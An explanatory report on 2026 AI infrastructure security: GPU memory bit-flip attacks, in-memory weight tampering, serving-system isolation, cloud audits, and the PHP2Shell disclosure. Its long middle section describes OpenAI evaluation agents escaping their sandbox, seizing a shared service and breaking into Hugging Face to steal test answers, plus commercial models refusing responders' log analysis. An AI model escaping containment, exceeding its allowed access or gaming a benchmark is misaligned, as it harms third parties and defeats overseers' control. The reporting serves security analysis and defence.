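Nvidia's main advice against GPUHammer was to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the card can repair errors. On these cards, each group of 16 bytes probably has one extra byte. The code can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but three may go unnoticed or lead to a wrong repair. ECC works well against rare, random faults, which seldom hit the same 16 bytes twice. It also stopped the earlier attacks, because they flipped so few bits.

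At GPUThor's rates, some groups suffer several flips; with error correction off, the researchers found 387 groups with two flips and two with three across four memory banks on each of four cards. With error correction on, which they could test only on the A6000, they still caused about one unrepairable error an hour. Each error disables the card until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud, so an attacker who resumed immediately could keep the card offline for about a quarter of the time. The researchers also gained administrator rights with error correction on, partly because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects the error.

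The researchers told Nvidia and the largest cloud companies on 29 April 2026. Nvidia asked them to keep the findings private until 25 August, when it planned to publish a notice. During those 118 days, a smaller provider could have followed Nvidia's public advice exactly without knowing that the researchers had defeated it.

Every card in the table is a workstation model with GDDR6. Nvidia's main data-centre chips, such as the H100, use another type of memory, so these results do not show that the chips running the largest AI models are vulnerable. But providers also rent out the workstation cards. Lin and colleagues tested four card models, three of them in a cloud whose operator gave customers no way to switch on error correction. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) adds that error correction is commonly off by default on cards of this type.

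### A model altered after its checks

In October 2026, CNN reported on a more targeted kind of tampering (Lyngaas, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). The research came from Eclypsium, which sells hardware and firmware security. Nvidia was a partner in the work, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

Checking that a model file is genuine before loading it does not protect the weights once they are in memory. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a "sufficiently privileged component" can change them while the model is running. Checking the file again would not reveal the change, because the file itself stays intact.

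The Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations. In one, researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says such an attack can take less than a minute. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) explains that an altered programming model might start to recommend unsafe components. Changes like these would be much harder to notice than the collapse in accuracy caused by GPUHammer.

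Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protection blocks them. Its reply is partly convincing, because the attacker first needs extensive rights on the machine, and an intruder with those rights can do plenty of other damage. But attackers can get such rights through container escapes and the newer Rowhammer attacks. Eclypsium showed what an intruder could do next, and two independent hardware experts endorsed the findings.

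### One user's name in another user's answer

Customers of an AI service share a model server as well as the hardware it runs on. The server caches intermediate results for all of them in the graphics processor's memory, and its software tracks where each customer's results are stored. The processor performs the calculations it receives without identifying whose data they use.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, showed that an attacker who controls that software can expose one user's data to another. They used a known flaw to take over an old version of vLLM on their own machine, then replaced the function that looks up each request's stored results. The new function always pointed to the first request. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves at the same moment, both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!". The data had moved between users inside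 the graphics processor, which ordinary security tools don't monitor.

Their defence, GIFT, assumes that the model server will have flaws. It is a reasonable assumption, since developers made about 7,500 changes to vLLM in a year. The server mostly decides what should run where and doesn't need to read the prompts, so GIFT gives it only encrypted data:

1. The user's device converts the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key.
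2. The model server schedules the request without being able to read it.
3. A small separate program, the monitor, decrypts the data and sends it to the graphics processor.
4. The monitor tracks which user owns each stretch of the chip's memory and blocks any calculation that would mix two users' data.
5. It encrypts the answer with the owner's key before handing it back to the server.

Shi and colleagues worked out in advance how data moves through each of the small programs the chip runs, because tracking every instruction on the chip would be far too slow. The monitor blocks any unrecognised program. It has 5,600 lines of code, compared with 146,000 in vLLM, so there is much less code to check.

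In its developers' tests, GIFT reduced the number of requests a busy system could handle by at most 5%, with a negligible effect on waiting times. To use GIFT, a company would have to change its users' software as well as its servers, and analyse new chip programs before using them. GIFT does not cover attacks that slow the service, corrupt answers or infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. It would not stop GPUHammer or the vLLM bug that made one user's request corrupt the calculations for another's.

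### Twenty-five newer cloud providers

SemiAnalysis ran its container test as part of a wider study of "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out graphics processors. Between April and July 2026, it examined 32 clusters from 25 providers. The testers compared software versions with public security notices, checked settings, and tried some attacks between their own accounts. They looked only for publicly known kinds of flaws, some more than three years old.

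SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry, rates these providers and promotes its own auditing tool in the article, so it gains from findings that make buyers want its ratings. It also names few providers and rarely says how many had a given problem, so the study is better evidence of how separation fails than of how often it fails. Still, the providers either confirmed fixes in writing or let SemiAnalysis verify them, so the problems were probably real.

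The most serious case resulted from several ordinary mistakes. One provider ran its customers on a shared Kubernetes system, against the advice of the makers of its isolation software. Some of the programs were more than two years out of date, internal network rules were too loose, and a management service was reachable from the internet. The testers took an afternoon to build an attack that ran code in a second account they owned. Another customer on the same system sold the public access to AI models. An attacker could have read the prompts of that customer's users and perhaps changed the replies. Changed replies are especially dangerous when a coding agent carries out whatever commands it receives.

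A different provider gave SemiAnalysis a monitoring page with a key that could read every customer's records, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. The records held details such as project names, storage use and numbers of requests, so the leak exposed information about the customers' work rather than their models or prompts.

SemiAnalysis also found weak separation in the networks between servers. On one cluster, it could see 532 machine names and connection points, including those of other customers, because a default network group was still active. On another, its four machines could not contact one another over the internal network, yet SemiAnalysis could see 80 machines on it. The provider blamed one missing key on the rush to hand the cluster over, which is a small example of deployment moving faster than security.

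The clearest mismatch between design and use involved BlueField, an Nvidia network card that contains a complete small computer. Providers use it to keep customers separate, but by default it trusts the administrator of the machine it sits in. In a company's own data centre, that administrator is an employee, but a cloud customer who rents a whole machine often has administrator rights too. The card then trusts the customer it is supposed to confine. Nvidia offers a stricter mode, but SemiAnalysis found at least one machine where access to the card was open.

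Only a few of the providers tracked security notices automatically, and most installed fixes monthly or less often. Older companies also had gaps. Microsoft's Azure passed every version check in one comparison but had an outdated Nvidia driver in another environment.

### Demonstrations and real leaks

The GIFT leak, the Eclypsium tampering, and GPUHammer and its successors are demonstrations by researchers, and none of these studies reports a criminal using the method against a real customer. SemiAnalysis's findings are stronger evidence of risk because they come from commercial systems with real customers. However, the testers ran code only in their own accounts, so the findings show just that an attacker could have got through.

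Leaks between users have happened without an attacker. In 2023, a caching bug in ChatGPT showed some people the titles and histories of other users' chats, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. For most organisations, a provider's mistake is probably more likely to expose data than another customer who flips bits in shared memory.

The lack of known attacks is only modestly reassuring, because a customer cannot inspect the provider's hardware and theft inside a graphics processor might leave no trace in ordinary logs. Providers also have commercial reasons to say little. One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword a published sentence reporting an earlier finding about visible machines.

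### The price of stronger separation

Error correction has the lowest overhead of the main defences. It uses about 6% of a card's memory and slows work by roughly 10%, according to Particle.news' *GPUHammer Attack Prompts Nvidia to Mandate ECC on GDDR6 AI GPUs*, a news summary. The slowdown will vary with the task. GPUThor has weakened the case for relying on error correction, but a provider that leaves it off is open to much simpler attacks.

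A customer with a dedicated machine doesn't share the chip or its memory with other customers, but pays for the time the machine sits idle. If a company keeps a rented chip busy for a quarter of the day, each useful hour costs four times the hourly rent. Dedicated machines may still share a network, storage and monitoring with other customers, and many of the problems SemiAnalysis found were in these shared systems. The largest AI developers generally rent whole clusters without the provider's software on them and let the provider view their systems but not change them. Small companies rarely have the budget or staff to do this.

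Confidential computing uses hardware to hide a program's data even from the host's operating system and administrators. This protects against the kind of host Eclypsium warned about, which neither GIFT alone nor a virtual machine does. Shi and colleagues built a version of GIFT with this protection. It reduced throughput by up to 7%, or 10.7% when the server used speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead. At 10.7%, a company would need about 112 chips to do the work of 100. The protection also requires suitable hardware and doesn't remove flaws in that hardware.

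Wiping a machine between customers is meant to remove anything the previous customer left behind. Reinstalling the operating system is not enough, because the BlueField network card keeps its own software. The server's management controller, a small computer administrators use to control the machine remotely, also has its own firmware. Nvidia's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in one widely used version of this firmware. SemiAnalysis recommends reinstalling the network card's software and firmware along with everything else.

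Wiping a machine between customers takes up a larger share of a provider's available time when rentals are short. If a full wipe took an hour, the provider would lose about 0.1% of that time on month-long rentals but a third of it on two-hour ones. Thorough wipes are therefore least practical for short rentals, which also put the most strangers on the same machine.

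## The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

Developers upload models and datasets to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and its servers open each dataset so that visitors can preview and search it. Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI got into Hugging Face's internal systems through those servers. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security organisation, reported two weeks later in *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) that no human had directed the attack.

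OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a flaw, and had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access, but they found flaws in a supporting service and got out. OpenAI's technical report on the incident partly attributes what they did next to tasks that may be impossible. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions and broke in to get them.

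### How uploaded data ran as code

A dataset can include settings that specify where its files are and how to read them. Hugging Face processed uploads with many identical programs, called workers, which followed these settings automatically, so anyone who uploaded a dataset could control part of what a worker did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes this kind of processing as the point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed".

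The agents first uploaded a dataset whose settings pointed to files on the worker. Hugging Face checked the web addresses that a dataset referred to, but not locations on the worker's disk, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze. The worker opened its own configuration, which included passwords for other internal systems, and returned the contents as if they were the first rows of a table. According to OpenAI's timeline, the leak came three minutes after the upload, before the agents had run any code of their own.

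They managed that eleven and a half hours later, at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. A dataset's settings could also contain a template, which is text with blanks for software to fill in. The template language could run program instructions as well, and nothing confined it, so a line of text in a stranger's upload ran as a program on Hugging Face's worker.

LMDeploy's image loader had a similar weakness because it fetched any address a user supplied. Hugging Face could remove the risk by refusing to process uploads, but it would lose the previews and search that make a large collection of datasets usable. It is safer to open each upload in a sealed environment that holds no secrets and can't reach anything else, but the workers that processed uploads at Hugging Face ran inside its production system and held live credentials.

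The agents needed accounts to upload anything. They found credentials for 14 users in a public dataset on Hugging Face.

### From one worker to several clusters

A break-in on one worker could have stayed a small incident. Instead, the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, by OpenAI's account. They needed few further software flaws to do it, because the credentials they found along the way let them into more and more systems:

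1. The worker could contact the cloud's metadata service, the same source of temporary credentials that the attacker on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy tried to reach. With those credentials, the agents could pass for the machine the worker ran on.
2. Among the cluster's stored secrets was a signing key. Internal systems accept a digital pass if it carries the right signature, so the agents could now issue valid passes to themselves.
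3. At 22:43 on Saturday, they used the credential of a connector, a tool that links several clusters. A mistake during setup had put the connector's account in the group with unlimited rights.

The accounts differ on how much access the agents gained in the third step. noze describes full administrator rights over several clusters, while OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one cluster and the ability to start a highly privileged program in another. In both accounts, the agents could change the machines that Hugging Face runs on.

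From there they obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts, its staff messaging system and its source code. A key to the private network let them reach 181 devices. By the end they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

An account that works everywhere saves administrators effort, and storing a key next to the programs that use it is convenient. Both seem tolerable as long as only the company's own programs run inside the cluster. The uploaded datasets let outside code run there, as an open dashboard did for Ray.

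### Counting the attack

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline that the company published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. noze breaks them down by day:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment, setting up a base |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
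| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through the clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, securing access, cleaning up |

Nearly 5,000 of the actions came before the agents were inside Hugging Face, so the total overstates the attack on the company. The total could also be too low. The company says it reconstructed the actions from logs it recovered from the agents' base, and agents could also have acted elsewhere (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

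That base was an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Like many of the model servers found by internet scans, the application required no login, and the agents took it over. They did not breach Modal's own platform. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents got into four accounts on four outside services in total, and that most of the 17,600 actions failed.

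The number of agents is better established than the number of actions. METR, a research non-profit that investigated the agents' behaviour, found that 1,206 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that over 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face (reported in Muncaster, 2026).

### What the agents left alone

Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and its published software matched the expected fingerprints. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appear to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. The agents also read an internal database and records of searches on the dataset server. According to noze, they wrote nothing to the database, and network records rule out bulk copying from it.

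Tampering would have been worse than theft for the site's users, because it could have led to a supply-chain attack like the one through LiteLLM. The agents had write access to Hugging Face's code. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that finding no unauthorised package does not show that nobody could have made one. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code, yet OpenAI describes an agent that modified a private repository, proposed the change and set off an automatic build. The change never reached a product. The review probably describes what remained in the code afterwards, rather than everything the agents did to it.

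The agents were looking for test answers, and that aim probably limited the damage more than Hugging Face's defences did. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, told Forlini that the agents sent every destructive command to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. An attacker with the same access could have tried to plant malicious models.

### Why a third of the infrastructure had to go

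Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem. The agents had left code from their tests all over the company's machines. Tests of hacking skill contain attack code by design, so responders struggled to distinguish harmless leftovers from a real rootkit and rebuilt any system they had doubts about.

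The figure therefore reflects uncertainty as well as damage. A co-writer of the post-mortem argues in an article for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that when an attacker produces so much misleading evidence, rebuilding from known-good copies is better than reconstructing "a possibly hallucinated attack path". That is sensible advice for a company that keeps clean copies and can quickly start new machines from them, but it would be much harder to follow for one that set up its servers by hand over several years. None of the published accounts gives the cost of Hugging Face's rebuild.

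### Alarms over a weekend

The first passwords leaked at 04:38 UTC on Saturday. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The agents were therefore active inside the company's systems for almost 58 hours.

Several security tools detected signs of the attack. According to noze, staff did not raise the severity of the alarms as they should have, so nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Hugging Face says an AI-assisted system for sorting security signals connected the alarms and exposed the break-in. The two accounts are consistent if the system made that connection late.

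The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that such signals didn't always get through that quickly before. A daily review would not have been enough, because the agents took control of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

### Models that refused to read the evidence

Hugging Face then used commercial AI models to help work out what the thousands of actions in the attack had done. This meant giving the models real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked many of the requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes Hugging Face's statement that they "refused a large part of that work".

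The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis also found things that a simpler search had missed. The agents had encoded much of the data they sent, and by noze's account a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. A company that relied on such a search would have left most of the stolen credentials in use.

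Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to the refusals, and the blocked work was analysis of the logs, so there is no evidence that the refusals let the attack run longer. The company says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. A provider can't easily tell a responder from an attacker when both submit the same code. But in this case the safeguards restrained only the responders, because OpenAI had switched off its own models' protections for the test.

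Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to test it before an incident. Running the model in-house also avoids sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. This requires suitable graphics processors, or a way to get them at short notice, and staff time to check that the model can do the work. Hugging Face employs specialists in running models, but a hospital or a small manufacturer would more likely need an outside firm with such a model ready, and would have to agree terms with it before an incident.

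### Two warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had two opportunities to stop the evaluation before the agents reached Hugging Face. On Saturday 27 June, a security tool detected a machine inside the research environment checking other machines for open entrances. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were passing messages through a shared internal service. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

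The agents kept using the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled credentials, blocked the weak points it knew of and reported a flaw to the service's maker. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the first minutes of 8 July agents had found another way to the internet.

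On 5 July, the responders treated the problem as a faulty service and repaired it, which would have been reasonable if it had been a fault. But the agents were still working on the same tasks, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. OpenAI concedes that the significance of the agents' messages "was not apparent to leaders" responsible for the response, and that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. IANS Research describes the breach as a failure of incident response (*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, 2026).

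OpenAI was also slow to learn what its agents had done. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. New alarms on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to a set of Hugging Face credentials. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, and announced this the following day.

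### A new kind of attacker or an ordinary failure

OpenAI concludes from the incident that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, moves one step at a time or is limited by the attention of a few people. Agents can try many routes at once, share what they find and combine weaknesses that look harmless when assessed separately. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents in this way soon.

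Horatau (2026), writing as a security engineer in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, rejects that emphasis and argues that OpenAI had not built its test environment to hold hostile code. The agents ran in separate containers, but all of them could write to one shared service, many used the same password for it, and the service had internet access. Designers of web browsers have long assumed that any sealed environment will eventually fail, so they limit what an attacker can reach afterwards. In Horatau's view, OpenAI did not do this, and much of what the company presents as the models' ability was also due to the environment's bad design.

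Others share this view. Muncaster quotes Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, who points out that humans lowered the safeguards and chose to continue after the warnings. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that industry critics blame security lapses at AI companies for many of the recent incidents.

The record supports Horatau on the causes. A shared password, an account with far too many rights and a signing key within reach of a compromised program are familiar mistakes, and so is resuming work before understanding an intrusion. Similarly, noze attributes the most serious escalation at Hugging Face to ordinary misconfigurations.

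On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found key material left over from earlier activity and used it to regain control of the shared service. Horatau blames the clean-up after the first compromise for leaving the material there, but the more likely failure is that OpenAI had not yet noticed the second compromise. OpenAI dates the theft of the service's signing key to 13 July, a week after that clean-up.

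Horatau's argument also fits OpenAI better than Hugging Face. OpenAI put the agents in a weak environment, whereas Hugging Face was running an ordinary business with ordinary mistakes in it. Why those mistakes suddenly mattered is a separate question, and here OpenAI has a point. Suppose each attempt to break in has the same small chance p of success, and the attacker makes n independent attempts:

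**chance that at least one attempt succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The assumption that an attacker's attention and labour are limited failed at Hugging Face. If one attempt in a thousand works, an attacker who gives up after 50 has about a 5% chance of getting in, while one who makes 5,000 has a chance of over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, since agents learn from failures and repeat one another's mistakes, but making more of them has a similar effect. A company with an obscure misconfiguration may have stayed safe for years because nobody had the patience to find it.

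The same formula shows why Horatau's remedy still works. Good isolation makes p zero for a whole group of routes, so the number of agents trying them doesn't matter.

If a skilled person could make one attempt a minute for eight hours a day, the attack's 17,600 actions would take about 37 working days. Eight such people could have finished in the four and a half days that the agents took. On that rough assumption, a well-funded group could already have mounted an attack of this size, and agents mainly remove the need to recruit people for it. Agents also waste a great deal of effort. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, published by iTnews, describes a Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem that drew on nearly 700 security chiefs. The Alliance found that the agents took "paths no human would take" and considers fears of an all-powerful attacker somewhat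 overblown.

The incident is weaker evidence about what criminals can do now. The model behind most of the attack was an unreleased prototype that OpenAI had trained to work persistently and in groups, and some agents had far more computing time per task than OpenAI's products allow. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part, with reduced safeguards. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker and obtained credentials, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to read the wider cluster and its secrets. This suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was less capable than the prototype, although the gap may not last long. OpenAI also has an interest in stressing how new the threat is, because a novel attack makes its own failure look harder to avoid.

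The two sides disagree less about what companies should do. OpenAI accepts that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and it recommends limited rights, isolation and strong authentication, as security engineers have for decades. Its main addition is that companies should use their own agents to keep testing these protections. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by noze, ends with a similar point: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Many companies will have to change their priorities, even though the incident adds no new principle of security. An account with excessive rights, once a low priority for repair, now needs early attention, while AI is also increasing the number of flaws people find.

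### What each company changed

Hugging Face closed both routes through its dataset processing, replaced the stolen credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution. It tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and, according to noze, stopped programs in them from contacting the metadata service. It advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the attack to law enforcement.

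The block on the metadata service may be the most valuable of these changes. Like the setting Sysdig recommended for LMDeploy servers, it helps even against flaws that nobody has found yet.

Hugging Face wanted OpenAI to bear part of the cost. It asked for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing time, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*).

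OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, shut down the prototype and its relatives, and locked away their weights. It also removed the shared service from the research environment. Code from high-risk tests must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so a single failure should no longer let an agent escape. The new rules bar these tests from direct or indirect internet access, apart from a restricted service that some of them need. This is less convenient for researchers, since many tasks involve installing software or looking things up. OpenAI has not published the cost, but it gave up a model that it had put training and research into.

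In the change most relevant to the alert of 27 June, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the work when automated monitoring of the models' reasoning raises a severe alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the evaluation continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate in hindsight, already knowing what to look for. An alert did reach the responders on 27 June, so earlier detection helps only if they act on it. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem recommends, among other measures, that each agent have a named human owner and that authority to shut it down be agreed in advance.

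When OpenAI published its report in August, it had planned but not yet introduced some of its other measures, including tools to halt one kind of evaluation across the whole company and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the suit's main claims are that OpenAI became a "public nuisance" by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. "Public nuisance" is a term in state law for conduct that endangers the public. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

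The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

Other states had already pressed OpenAI for answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of attorneys general who accuse the company of having "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. But OpenAI had kept the prototype for internal research, so rules that apply only to released models might not have covered it.

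Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US law against computer intrusion. He compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread beyond its author's control and led to a conviction. A criminal case might be harder to bring against OpenAI because it did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

California's case relies more on what OpenAI should have expected. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The dispute between OpenAI and Horatau bears directly on that claim. If groups of agents are a new kind of attacker, OpenAI can argue that it could not have foreseen what they would do, but the danger was easier to foresee if the cause was poor isolation. The dates OpenAI gives are awkward for its defence, because by 5 July it knew that agents in this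 evaluation had taken administrator-level control of one of its systems, and it let the evaluations resume two days later.

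## The PHP emergency of October 2026 and the limits of patching

OpenAI's models also look for flaws on behalf of software maintainers. In August 2026 they helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. PHP is general web software, but organisations that host AI follow the same patching routine as everyone else, and many of them run PHP without knowing it. Adrian Sanabria, a security practitioner, lists routers, storage devices and remote server management tools among the products that contain it. The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, were more than the usual patching routine could comfortably handle.

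### From private report to installed fix

Most software makers and researchers follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure, which is meant to get a fix to users before attackers learn of the flaw:

1. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers.
2. Everyone who knows about it agrees to stay silent until a set date. This period is called an embargo.
3. The maintainers confirm the flaw and write a fix, which they may share early with large hosting companies and distributors.
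4. On the agreed date, they publish the repaired version and an advisory with a CVE number.
5. Users install the new version, usually in their next scheduled round.

*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the early steps from the inside. Someone on the team reads each report, tries to reproduce the problem and checks it against a written policy on what counts as a vulnerability. Daubois asks impatient researchers not to nudge the team in public, since that reveals the bug before a fix exists.

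For the last step, CIS, a US non-profit that publishes security standards, recommends installing application updates automatically at least once a month. This is reasonable if few people can find the same flaw before it is disclosed, and if attackers need some time after the advisory to build a working attack.

### A flaw that nobody could use

PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use. If a request reached that limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted its memory. On one common type of web server, a stranger could trigger this before any of the website's own code had run, so a login page gave no protection. In the second, similar flaw, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, which a later request could then use. Both flaws allowed remote code execution.

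According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer first noticed the memory problem in 2024 while fixing an issue that an outside audit had found. The security team worked out several possible fixes, but each had a drawback. One might break existing websites, another might let attackers crash servers, and another required changes to many add-ons by other developers. The team needed consensus and could not reach it, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

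*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes this as a decision to take no action, which is harsher than the foundation's account of repeated attempts. Either way, the team gave the problem low priority because nobody knew how to exploit it. That was a defensible choice in 2024, since the team had few developers and other flaws were clearly harmful.

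AI models made it untenable. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. On 11 August, one of Calif's researchers reported an attack that exploited the old memory problem and worked without special conditions. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and Wiz added further ways to attack it on 24 August. In Krebs (2026), *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, Wiz's researchers describe the chain of steps as "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and say frontier models lowered that barrier.

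Three teams found the same flaw within two weeks, after it had gone unfixed for two years. That undermines the first assumption behind the embargo, because if three friendly teams can find a flaw separately, a hostile one might too. The coincidence is slightly less striking because Calif was working within OpenAI's own programme and the teams may have used similar models.

### How the silence broke

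PHP released the public fix 71 days after Calif's report, which stayed confidential for almost all of that time. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. PHP brought the release forward by a day but could not publish immediately because volunteers and staff were still packaging the fix.

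Early on 21 October, the security company Chainguard released software images that already contained the fix. Like other distributors, it had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. The foundation complains that attackers could then study the repaired program "while every other PHP user was still waiting for the release". AI agents are getting better at finding flaws by studying repaired programs. Chainguard did not answer Greig's questions about the allegation.

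PHP's updates appeared at 13:40 UTC, 22 hours and 40 minutes after the rumours began, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). One volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages for the hurried release. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had begun blocking known forms of the attack at 03:02, more than ten hours before the fix.

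The leak does not explain the first attacks, however. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the earliest attempts to 17 October, three days before the rumours. Amazon also saw some exploitation on its decoys before the flaws became public. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. If they found the flaws themselves, even an unbroken embargo would have left every PHP user exposed for at least four days.

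Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, considers the process a model in some ways but thinks it broke down "at the moment of truth". Whittaker argues that the embargo largely held and probably prevented many break-ins, since the aim was to get fixes to the largest web hosts first. Whittaker is more convincing on the outcome, though the flaws' difficulty also helped.

An embargo gets harder to keep as more organisations join it. If 100 companies receive a patch early and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Leaving companies out makes a leak less likely, but those companies then can't start patching until attackers can also start working on the flaw. LiteLLM faced the same choice on a smaller scale when it gave its paying customers a fix three weeks early.

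### Why websites went offline

Security agencies in Britain, the EU and the US advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider taking their systems offline, where attackers could not reach them. Irei (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites amid fears that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes.

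Wikipedia runs on software written in PHP. The Wikimedia Foundation told the BBC that it had closed several systems as a precaution until it could patch them safely, according to the Taiwanese report *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (阿利恩, 2026). Some readers lost access to parts of Wikipedia on 21 October. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) reports that the maintenance ended at 00:30 UTC the next day, 10 hours and 50 minutes after PHP released the fix. That is very fast for an organisation of Wikimedia's size, but it still meant most of a day of disruption.

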